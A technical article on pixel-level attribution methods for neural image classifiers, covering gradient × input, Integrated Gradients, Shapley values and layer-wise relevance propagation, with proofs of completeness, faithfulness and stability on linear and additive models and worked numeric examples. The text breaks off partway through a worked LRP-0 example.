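# Trustworthiness properties of pixel-level attribution for neural network classifiers

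## What a pixel attribution is

Pixel attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of image classifiers. Each technique takes a trained neural network, an image and a class, and returns a number for every pixel. The number should express how much the pixel contributed to the network's output for that class. Together, the numbers form an attribution map, which can be drawn in colour as a heatmap. The literature also uses the names saliency map, sensitivity map and feature relevance. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei et al., 2025) reports that researchers have used attributions to debug models, to make COVID-19 detectors rely less on shortcuts and to study how molecular structure relates to activity.

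*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, includes a photograph of a dog next to a copy of the book. VGG-16, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, gave its highest probability, 35%, to "greyhound". The dog, the background or the book may have produced this output. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) states the general question as "Which parts of the input were most responsible for this prediction?"

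Molnar tried three methods. Vanilla Gradient, which colours each pixel by how steeply the output responds to it, marked the dog and some areas around the book. SmoothGrad, which averages such maps over many noisy copies of the image, gave a similar result. Grad-CAM, which computes importance in the network's last convolutional layer and stretches the coarse result to the size of the image, marked only the book. If all three methods are meant to measure the same thing, at least one does it badly. But they may measure slightly different things, and we need some definitions to tell which is the case.

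### Scores, slopes and baselines

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one brightness per pixel. Colour images have three numbers per pixel, which papers handle differently. For the plain gradient method, *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, adds up the absolute slopes of the three colour channels, while *Feature salience* (2026) keeps three values per pixel. The worked examples use a grey image of two pixels, x = (1, 0.5), where 0 is black and 1 is white.

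The *class score*, or logit, f(x) is the number the network computes for a class before converting the scores of all classes into probabilities. The conversion is p = exp(f) / Σₖ exp(fₖ), where the sum runs over all classes k. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88. Attribution methods usually work on the score because a class's probability also changes when another class's score changes.

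The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the score, (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ). Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes and the others stay fixed. For f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, the gradient is (3, −2), so brightening the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score.

A slope describes the effect of a small change to a pixel, whereas measuring what the pixel contributed requires a second image for comparison, called the *baseline*, x′. The method then divides the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the pixels. In the example, the score is 3 for the image and 1 for an all-black baseline, so the difference is 2. The choice of baseline is contested. *AGOP as Explanation* uses black and calls this standard practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, consider black almost always wrong for images and prefer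 a blurred copy or the mean image, because black pixels are themselves part of a picture's content and so are a poor way to represent "nothing there".

An *attribution map* is a list φ(f, x, x′) = (φ₁, …, φₙ) with one score per pixel. In the example, the map (3, −1) divides the difference of 2 between the two pixels, with the first raising the classifier's score and the second lowering it. Heatmaps often don't show the sign. Every method in *AGOP as Explanation* yields a non-negative map, so a viewer can't distinguish a pixel that counted against "greyhound" from one that counted for it.

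### Three kinds of model

How much we can prove about an attribution depends heavily on the model. The simplest is a *linear model*, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, such as 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. An *additive model* has the form f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ) + b, where each g is a function of a single pixel, as in x₁² + x₂. A pixel's effect can be nonlinear in an additive model, but it never depends on any other pixel. The product x₁x₂ is not additive, because changing the first pixel makes no difference when the second is black (x₂ = 0) but does otherwise.

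Most of the classifiers that people want explained are neither. A *ReLU network* consists of layers of units that each compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant called the bias. The smallest example is a single unit, max(0, x₁ − x₂). When it is fixed which units are on (z > 0) and which are off, the network's output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The space of images therefore divides into *linear regions*, connected sets of images on which the network is a single linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, with w and b specific to the region. The single unit has two regions. Its score is x₁ − x₂ where x₁ is larger than x₂, and 0 elsewhere. A deep network has an enormous number of regions, and its pixels interact, because changing one pixel can switch off a unit through which other pixels affected the score.

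### Gradient × input

The use of gradients for pixel attribution goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the class score. The paper starts from a linear model, where the size of each weight shows the importance of its pixel. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so the paper uses the gradient of the class score at the given image instead. This amounts to replacing the network with the linear model that best fits it near that image.

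A weight alone, however, does not show what a pixel contributed. A heavily weighted pixel that happens to be black adds nothing to a weighted sum. The simplest attribution that takes this into account is *gradient × input*, which multiplies each slope by the pixel's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If the baseline is not black, the first factor becomes xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The table applies the formula to the two-pixel image (1, 0.5), with black as the baseline.

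| Model | f(x) − f(x′) | Gradient × input | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 | 2 | (3, −1) | 2 |
| Additive: x₁² + x₂ | 1.5 | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| ReLU unit without bias: max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| ReLU unit with bias: max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

There is little to dispute about attribution for the linear model. Each pixel gets its weight times its brightness, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a black image. In the additive model, x₁² contributes 1 when x₁ = 1, but its slope there is 2, so gradient × input gives the pixel a score of 2. Gradient × input can also give a pixel too little credit. Sarpong and Commey give the example 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. The curve is almost flat at x = 1, so the pixel's score is only 0.034.

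The last row is an extreme case of the same problem, which is called saturation. The two pixels together lowered the score from 1 to 0, but at the image itself the unit is off, so both slopes are zero and the map is blank.

The other ReLU unit comes out right because it has no bias. Inside a linear region, the gradient × input scores add up to w·x, which is f(x) − b, where b is the combined effect of all the biases in the network. Without biases, b is zero and the scores add up to f(x). Sarpong and Commey list the method as adding up correctly only when the model is linear. That is too strict, because their own survey gives a formula that recovers f(x) by adding bias terms to gradient × input, and a ReLU network without biases has no such terms.

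When the baseline is black, the formula always gives a black pixel a score of zero, however the network uses that pixel. If the dog's black nose made VGG-16 favour "greyhound", gradient × input could not show it.

Deng and colleagues treat gradient × input as the starting point for a family of methods that multiply a pixel's distance from a baseline by an average of gradients. The best known, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the image. Other methods work differently; layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes the class score back through the network layer by layer.

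### Attribution, localisation and causation

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* states that pixels with large slopes can be expected to lie where the object is. This is a reasonable guess for a good classifier, and it has led many researchers to test heatmaps against boxes that people have drawn around objects. In one test, the pointing game, a map passes if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. Another test divides the area shared by the box and the highlighted region by the total area they cover.

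Sarpong and Commey object that these tests confuse a plausible map with a faithful one. If a classifier relies on pixels outside the box, a map that fits the box perfectly is wrong about the classifier. Conversely, Grad-CAM's map of the greyhound photograph misses the dog but could still be faithful. Molnar writes that highlighting the book makes no sense, yet the map would be right if VGG-16 relied on the area around the book. This may be unlikely, but the photograph can't rule it out.

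Visual salience is another reason not to trust a map just because it picks out the object. *Feature salience* concludes that the maps depend more on what stands out visually in an image than on what is informative for the task. The comparison included a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness and does not use the network. Such a filter would highlight a sharply outlined dog whether or not any classifier had used the dog.

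Attributions are also misread as causal claims. Sarpong and Commey collect statements from applied papers that no standard attribution supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. This fails even for a linear model. If a pixel has a weight of 3 and a brightness of 0.5, gradient × input gives it a score of 1.5, but raising its brightness by one unit would add 3 to the prediction.

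Deng and colleagues generally hold that attributions measure associations rather than causal effects. This is clearly right for claims about the world. Suppose an attribution for a chest X-ray classifier gives a high score to a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its films. The attribution may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the label makes people ill. Causal claims about the classifier itself are easier to test, because anyone can alter a pixel, run the network again and see how the output changes. Deng and colleagues cite work that interprets one simple method, covering up a single input at a time, as a special case of an individual causal effect, where the effect is only on the network's output.

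### Disagreement without a ground truth

Attribution methods disagree on images other than the greyhound too. Deng and colleagues show visibly different maps from nine popular methods for the same picture of a bird. The most thorough measurements come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They ran six methods on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 1,449 test images. They compared the maps by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

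Two other methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, reached 0.8977. Both switch parts of the image on and off and fit a simple model to the results, and both scored whole patches instead of single pixels. The high figure may therefore be due as much to the methods' similarity and the use of patches as to either method being right.

Sarpong and Commey write that Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the original paper reports no such median. Krishna and colleagues use 0.50 as the threshold below which they count a disagreement as non-trivial.

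Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that gradient × input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, and the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, but methods from different pairs agreed much less. The first two methods multiply by the value of the input and the other two don't. This difference can't explain all of the disagreement on images, where the other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly.

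Deng and colleagues infer from the disagreement between methods that some must be unfaithful, assuming that each prediction has a single faithful attribution. Sarpong and Commey reject that assumption, using the example f(x) = x₁x₂ with both pixels white, so that the score is 1. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel ½. With a baseline whose first pixel is white and second is black, it gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct because they compare the image with different baselines. But some disagreements do reveal an error. In the same example, gradient × input with the black baseline gives each pixel 1, which is wrong as a division of the score because the attributions total 2.

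One can check pixel scores by hand for a two-pixel product but not for VGG-16, and nobody has a list of correct scores to compare a VGG-16 map against. Substitutes for such a list exist, but Deng and colleagues note that none is widely accepted as objective and that different evaluation strategies often lead to very different conclusions.

Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a follow-up study on a small tabular model, when explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0%. When asked how they settle such conflicts at work, 86% of respondents either named an ad hoc heuristic, such as how recent a method is, or had no way to settle them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends attribution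 for triage, debugging and a first audit, but describes it as insufficient on its own for explaining the network's internal computation.

### Completeness, faithfulness and stability

One way to evaluate an attribution method without knowing the correct map is to state the properties a good map must have, then prove from the method's formulas whether its maps have them. Sarpong and Commey point out that such a proof concerns the method itself, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each new dataset.

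*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline, Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′). *Faithfulness* requires the scores to reflect what the model does with the pixels, and the exact meaning has to be specified each time the term is used. *Stability* requires the scores to change only a little under small changes that should not matter. For changes to the image, a common formal version is ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for some fixed number L and all images x and y.

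None of these three properties is sufficient alone. A method that assigns the entire difference f(x) − f(x′) to the top left pixel and zero to the rest is complete for every model. A method that assigns zero to every pixel is perfectly stable. Faithfulness excludes such maps, but it is also the hardest of the three to define precisely. Each property poses a separate problem for linear models, additive models and deep networks, and a proof for one kind of model may not hold for another.

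## What can be proved for linear and additive models

For a linear model, a few lines of algebra show that gradient × input scores add up correctly, predict the exact effect of removing any set of pixels, and are stable. A model of three pixels illustrates the proofs:

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1

The image x = (1, 1, 2) has a class score of 3, and a baseline of zeros has a score of 1. (The value 2 is off the black-to-white scale of the earlier examples, but pixel values are often rescaled before they enter a network.) Multiplying the slopes 2, −1 and 0.5 by the pixel values gives contributions of 2, −1 and 1, which add up to the difference in scores, 3 − 1 = 2.

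### Linear models

For f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the score of pixel i is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). These scores satisfy completeness because b cancels in f(x) − f(x′), leaving Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the sum of the scores.

The proof for removal is nearly the same. Removing a pixel here means setting it to its baseline value. Let S be any set of pixels, and let z be the image after their removal. The pixels outside S have the same values in x and z, so their terms cancel:

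f(x) − f(z) = Σ φᵢ, summed over the pixels in S

In the example, pixels 1 and 3 have scores of 2 and 1, and removing both lowers the class score by their sum, from 3 to 0. Removing only pixel 2, whose score is −1, raises the class score to 4. In one exact sense, attribution is faithful if the scores of any set of pixels add up to the drop in the class score when that set is removed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call this requirement Sensitivity-n, where n is the size of the set. Completeness is the case in which the set is the whole image. For a linear model, 20 pixel scores are enough to predict the effect of removing any of the roughly one million sets of pixels in a 20-pixel image.

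For stability, compare the maps of two images x and y with the same baseline. The scores of pixel i differ by wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ), so

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ max |wᵢ| · ‖x − y‖

The largest weight in the example is 2. Increasing the first pixel from 1 to 1.1 raises its score from 2 to 2.2, so no smaller bound would hold. If the baseline is a blurred copy of each image, it changes with the image, so the bound needs an extra factor for the blur.

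Many attribution methods reduce to these same scores when the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues prove this for five methods, with a baseline of zero. One is gradient × input itself. Integrated Gradients uses an average slope, which equals the slope at the image because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. Occlusion sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the drop in output, so the removal proof applies with a set of one pixel. The other two, DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the output back through the network and replace the slope of each unit with a ratio of output to input. In a linear model, the slope and the ratio are both 1. So if two of these five methods disagree about a network when both use a baseline of zero, the network's nonlinearity must be the cause. Ancona and colleagues also found that the five methods gave nearly the same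 scores on a shallow network trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They infer that the network had become almost linear, with each word contributing independently of its context.

The plain gradient is not among the five. Its map for the example is (2, −1, 0.5), which sums to 1.5 and measures how sensitive the output is to each input rather than how much each input contributes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar is better put into the second, which has the larger slope. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Ranking the investments by slope therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, though both rankings are correct.

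These proofs are about the model, not the data. They hold even when a linear model gives a large weight to a suppressor variable, which here means a pixel that is useful only for cancelling noise in another pixel.

### The only possible scores for an additive model

An additive model, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ) + b, has no fixed weights, and the slope at the image is a poor substitute for them. In the earlier example x₁² + x₂, using the slope gave the first pixel twice the score it should have. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that a method has little freedom in how it scores an additive model if it meets three requirements proposed by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. One is completeness. The dummy property, which both papers call sensitivity, requires a score of zero for any pixel that never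 affects the output. The linearity property requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Linearity is a property of the attribution method, so it can hold even when the model is not linear.

Start with a model that consists of a single function gⱼ. No pixel except j affects its output, so by the dummy property all other pixels score zero. By completeness, pixel j then gets the entire difference gⱼ(xⱼ) − gⱼ(x′ⱼ). The constant b depends on no pixel at all, so its scores are all zero. Linearity allows us to add up the scores for the parts, and the score of pixel j in the full model must be

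φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − gⱼ(x′ⱼ)

For x₁² + x₂ at (1, 0.5), this gives 1 and 0.5, which add up to the correct 1.5. For a linear model, it again gives wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). Rewriting the same model by moving a constant from one g to another doesn't change the attributions, because the constant cancels in the difference.

The argument needs all three requirements, because other methods satisfy any two of them. Dividing f(x) − f(x′) equally among all pixels is complete and linear, but gives credit to pixels that don't affect the output. Dividing it equally among only the pixels that do affect the output is complete and has the dummy property, but it isn't linear, and in the three-pixel example it gives ⅔ to every pixel, including the one that lowers the output. Gradient × input has the dummy and linearity properties but isn't complete.

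Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value meet all three requirements, so they must agree on additive models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) check this directly in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Integrated Gradients integrates the slope of gⱼ from x′ⱼ to xⱼ, which gives the change in gⱼ. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding pixel j over all orders of adding the pixels. In an additive model, the terms of the other pixels cancel, so the effect is the same in every order. It is therefore enough to compute one order instead of all of them, which Sundararajan and colleagues point out number 10,000! for an image of 100 × 100 pixels.

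Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the dummy property too restrictive and keep only linearity in their own framework. One of their reasons is that, even for nonlinear models, a method that meets the requirements must equal gradient × input plus a remainder, which they bound for smooth functions. This objection is weak for additive models, because the only scores the requirements permit are also the exact removal effects.

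### Removing pixels from an additive model

The removal proof is almost the same for additive models. Pixels outside the set S keep their values, so their terms cancel, and the output changes by the sum of gⱼ(xⱼ) − gⱼ(x′ⱼ) over the pixels in S. For x₁² + x₂, removing the first pixel lowers the output by 1, removing the second lowers it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 1.5.

Ancona and colleagues state that their five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two pixels for which the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This is true of models whose pixels interact, but the nonlinear model x₁² + x₂ has no such pair. On that model, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, although gradient × input does not.

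Attribution scores can correctly predict the effect of every removal, for every image and a fixed baseline, if and only if the model is additive. To see why additivity is necessary, suppose the scores do predict every removal. Removing all pixels then changes the output by the sum of all scores, and removing all pixels except j changes it by that sum without φⱼ. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that φⱼ is the output for an image in which only pixel j differs from the baseline, minus the output for the baseline, so φⱼ depends only on xⱼ. Since the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of one-pixel functions. For any non-additive model, every attribution method therefore gets some removal wrong on some image.

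When the scores of an additive model are exact removal effects, a positive score means that the pixel's value raises the output compared with the baseline value. Making the pixel brighter could still lower the output, because the pixel's contribution may already be decreasing at that value.

### Averaging over many baselines

A method can also average scores over a collection of baseline images instead of using a single baseline. In an additive model, the score is then gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ over the collection. This equals the score against the mean image if the model is linear, but generally not if it is nonlinear. For example, if a pixel is black (0) in half of the images and white (1) in the other half, its mean is 0.5. With g(x) = x², a white pixel scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 against the mean image, but an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 against the separate images. Sarpong and Commey suggest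 both a mean image and an average over images, which are therefore different choices for a nonlinear model.

Whether Shapley values recover an additive model also depends on how the method fills in missing pixels. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that Shapley values exactly recover the model's component functions if the method draws the missing values without regard to the remaining pixels. If it draws values that fit the remaining pixels, the proof also requires the pixels to be statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph rarely are.

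For example, let f(x) = x₁, and suppose that in the data the second pixel always equals the first, with an average brightness of 0.5. For a white image, filling in a missing pixel without regard to the other gives scores of 0.5 and 0. Filling it in to match the other gives each pixel 0.25, because either pixel is enough to determine the output. The second pixel then gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, which violates the dummy property.

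The theorem is about exact Shapley values, which usually require too much computation to be practical. In a test on tabular data, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model and ran KernelSHAP, a popular approximation. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares two approximations that sample in pairs, for models in which some features contribute additively while others interact. The one based on orderings recovers the additive contributions exactly from a single pair of orderings, while the paired version of KernelSHAP is not guaranteed to recover them.

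### Stability when the functions curve

The stability of an additive model's attribution map depends on how steep the functions gⱼ are. If the slope of each gⱼ is at most Lⱼ in absolute value, a change in pixel j changes its score by at most Lⱼ times as much, and the whole map satisfies the stability inequality with L equal to the largest Lⱼ. For x₁² + x₂ with brightness between 0 and 1, L is 2.

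This guarantee fails without a bound on the slopes. If g is 0 up to a brightness of 0.5 and 1 above it, an invisible change from 0.499 to 0.501 moves the pixel's score from 0 to 1. A square root is continuous but infinitely steep at black, so it also has no finite L. Every method that meets the three requirements has this problem, because the requirements fully determine the scores.

A poorly chosen attribution method can add instability that the model does not have. The function max(0, x − 0.5) never has a slope above 1, and its correct score against a black baseline rises gradually from zero once the pixel is brighter than 0.5. Gradient × input instead jumps from zero to just over 0.5 as the pixel's brightness passes 0.5. One-pixel functions built from finitely many ReLU units always have bounded slopes, so the guarantee covers neural additive models built from such units, though training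 may make the bound large.

### The constant term

The model 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 5 has the same map as the original example, (2, −1, 1), although its class score is 7 instead of 3. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, trace this to a mismatch in numbers. A linear model of D pixels has D weights and a constant, which makes D + 1 parameters, and a map has only D scores. (Strictly, the counting argument assumes that scores vary continuously with the parameters. One could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but no practical method does.)

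The missing constant can decide the classification. If a rival class scores 2.5 on the same image, the original model's score of 3 is higher only because it includes a constant of 1, which the map does not show.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring the scores to add up to the class score itself, with no baseline, contradicts the dummy property. Suppose a model outputs 5 for every image. No pixel affects the output, so the dummy property requires every score to be zero, but the scores would also have to add up to 5. Every method therefore needs a convention for the constant. Completeness with a baseline x′ only requires the scores to add up to the difference f(x) − f(x′), where the constant cancels.

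Another convention is to build networks without biases. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet. For these networks, gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) also sets all biases to zero to make its explanations complete, but reports that the networks can recreate a bias from reliable features such as image edges. The constant may then reappear in the map as credit for the pixels in those features.

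A method can also score the constant separately. Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradients give every bias in the network its own score. In the example, the pixels get 2, −1 and 1, the bias gets 1, and the total is the class score of 3. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) similarly gives separate scores for the combined effect of the biases.

In a linear model the constant is the same for all images, so omitting it loses no information about any particular image. A ReLU network has a different constant in each linear region. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that a network's bias part alone correctly classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 1% for random guessing among the 100 classes. The constant evidently contains a good deal of information about the image.

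A baseline does not always remove the constant term either. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the constants cancel if the image and baseline lie in the same linear region, but not in general. The unit max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) is an extreme case because its constant falls from 1 at the black baseline to 0 at the image (1, 0.5), which accounts for the whole change of −1 in its output.

### Where the proofs fail: a product of two pixels

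Let f(x) = x₁x₂, with both pixels white and a black baseline. Removing either pixel lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing both. Exact scores would have to satisfy φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = 1 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, which is impossible. The table compares three candidate maps.

| Pixels removed | True drop | Map (1, 0) | Map (½, ½) | Map (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
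| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total error | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No other map has a smaller total error. The three errors are 1 − φ₁, 1 − φ₂ and 1 − φ₁ − φ₂. The sum of the first two minus the third is always 1, so their absolute values add up to at least 1, however the error is distributed among them.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for products of more pixels. It proves a lower bound on the total removal error of any per-pixel scores and computes the bound for up to 20 pixels. The computed values fit an exponential curve, and the paper conjectures that the growth continues. However, the number of sets also grows exponentially, and the average error per set is substantial but does not grow. At 20 pixels, the curve gives a total error of about 185,000 over roughly a million sets, or 0.18 per set, where the true drop is 1 for every set except the empty one. The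 paper also proves that the error vanishes if the whole group of pixels shares one score, which counts as lost when any member is removed.

The other pixels' terms do not cancel in x₁x₂, because the second pixel's contribution depends on the first, whereas in an additive model it is the same whether or not the first is present. The proof that only one list of scores is possible fails for the same reason, since it splits the model into a sum of one-pixel functions and x₁x₂ cannot be split that way.

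Completeness, the dummy property and linearity then no longer determine the scores. For example, switching on the pixels in a fixed order and crediting each with the change it causes satisfies all three properties, but it gives the product's entire output to whichever pixel comes last. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give (½, ½) here, but they differ on other interactions. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, report that for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, their method gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½). They call the preference for either somewhat subjective.

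An equal split also means that individual scores can't show whether features interact. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the Shapley value always divides an interaction evenly among the features involved. For the white image, the additive model ½x₁ + ½x₂ has the same map as x₁x₂, but removing one pixel lowers its output by ½ instead of 1. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. All three features get equal scores, although changing x₂ or x₃ affects the output twice as much as changing x₁.

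## How scores are propagated from the output back to pixels

Completeness, the dummy property and linearity do not determine the scores for a product such as x₁x₂. Propagation methods therefore divide the score one step at a time instead of dividing the whole function at once. They work backward through the classifier's computation, from the class score to the features behind it and then to the pixels, splitting the score among the inputs at each step. A single step is usually little more than a weighted sum, so there is an obvious way to divide it, but the obvious choices for each step may not combine into a sound division of the whole function.

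*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known method of this kind, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in which the propagated scores are called *relevances*. The paper develops the method for neural networks and for bag-of-words image classifiers, an older kind with only three steps to retrace.

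### From features to patches to pixels

A bag-of-words classifier starts by describing many small, overlapping patches of the image. Each description is a list of numbers that records, for example, the directions of the edges in the patch. The classifier compares every patch with a fixed vocabulary of typical patches, the "visual words", and pools the results, for instance by averaging them. This gives one list x for the whole image, in which xⱼ measures how strongly visual word j is present. A support vector machine then computes the class score by comparing x with training examples t:

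f(x) = b + Σₜ cₜ · k(t, x)

The kernel k measures how similar two lists are, and training sets the weights cₜ and the constant b.

The first backward step divides f(x) among the visual words. This division is exact if the kernel is a sum over visual words. The histogram intersection kernel, for example, sums min(tⱼ, xⱼ) over all j, which makes the class score an additive model of the entries of x. Each word gets the terms that contain its own entry, plus an equal share of b.

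Other kernels, such as the Gaussian, have no such sum, so the first step is an approximation. Bach and colleagues choose a point x₀ near x where the class score is zero. They then score each word by multiplying the class score's slope at x₀ in that word's entry by the difference between x and x₀ in the same entry. The error can be large when the function curves. With a single entry and f(x) = x² − 1, the class score at x = 3 is 8, but the approximation from the zero at x₀ = 1 gives 2 · 2 = 4.

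The second step divides each word's relevance among the patches in proportion to how much each patch added to the word's entry. If a word has a relevance of 6 and three patches added 1, 2 and 0 to its entry, they get 2, 4 and 0. A word that appears in no patch can still have relevance, because its absence may count for or against the class. All patches share that relevance equally. This step preserves the total exactly, but a patch's share may not match its effect on the class score. Under the intersection kernel, once a word's entry exceeds a training example's own entry, increasing it further doesn't change the kernel value for that example. Further patches with the same word may therefore add nothing to the class score but still get a proportional share of the relevance.

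The last step, from patches to pixels, is purely a convention. Each pixel in a patch gets an equal share of the patch's relevance, and a pixel in several patches gets the sum of its shares. Bach and colleagues justify this only by saying that they assume nothing about the structure inside a patch. Sharing relevance equally blurs the map. They trained a classifier to tell polygons from circles, using patches up to 36 pixels wide. In the resulting map, pixels near polygons had positive scores and pixels near circles had weakly negative ones, including pixels outside the shapes.

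With the intersection kernel, the pixel scores add up exactly to the class score, even though nobody has checked which pixels in a patch mattered. Bach and colleagues used this kernel on photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2009 benchmark. The maps suggested that blue sky counted towards "airplane" and that the tails of planes counted against it. These findings are plausible at the scale of patches, but the method can't support claims about finer detail.

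### Messages and the conservation equation

Bach and colleagues first considered applying the Taylor approximation to a whole neural network at once. This requires an image near x with a class score of zero, and the nearest such image often looks the same as x to a human, so the differences between the two make an uninformative map. LRP needs no second image because it goes through the network layer by layer.

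Let aᵢ be the output of unit i, and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. Unit i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, which adds up its contributions and its bias to zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ and outputs aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ). LRP sets the relevance of the output unit to f(x). It then gives each connection a number Rᵢ←ⱼ, called a *message*, which is the part of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i. The messages must satisfy two equations:

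Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

In the first equation, the messages out of a unit add up to its relevance. The second defines the relevance of a unit in the layer below as the sum of the messages into it. Summing the first equation over j and the second over i gives the same double sum, so the two layers have the same total relevance. This property is called *conservation*. When it holds at every layer, the pixel scores add up to f(x).

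Conservation does not determine the scores or make them meaningful, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample of their own. They take an additive model, f(x) = b + Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ), and two rules for dividing its output among V pixels. One gives each pixel a share of f(x) in proportion to the absolute value of gᵢ(xᵢ). The other gives each pixel gᵢ(xᵢ) itself plus b/V. Both conserve the total. For the earlier model 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1 at (1, 1, 2), where the contributions are 2, −1 and 1 and the class score is 3, the results are:

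| Rule | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share by absolute value | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Own contribution plus b/V | 2.33 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 3 |

The absolute-value rule gives every pixel the same sign as the class score, so the second pixel seems to support the class although it lowers the score. Bach and colleagues consider the other rule more plausible, but that rule would give 0.33 to a pixel that doesn't affect the score, which violates the dummy property.

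This freedom exists because a unit with n inputs has n messages but only one equation to constrain them. Each unit in the first layer of VGG-16 has 27 inputs, so 26 of its messages are free. Bach and colleagues suggest also requiring that, when a unit's relevance and total input are both positive, a larger positive contribution must not get a smaller message. But the absolute-value rule also meets this requirement, because it ranks the positive contributions correctly and is wrong only on the negative ones.

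### LRP-0 and why it equals gradient × input

The simplest LRP rule, now known as LRP-0 or LRP-z, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to the contributions of its inputs:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A network with two pixels, two hidden units and no biases shows how it works. For the image x = (1, 2),

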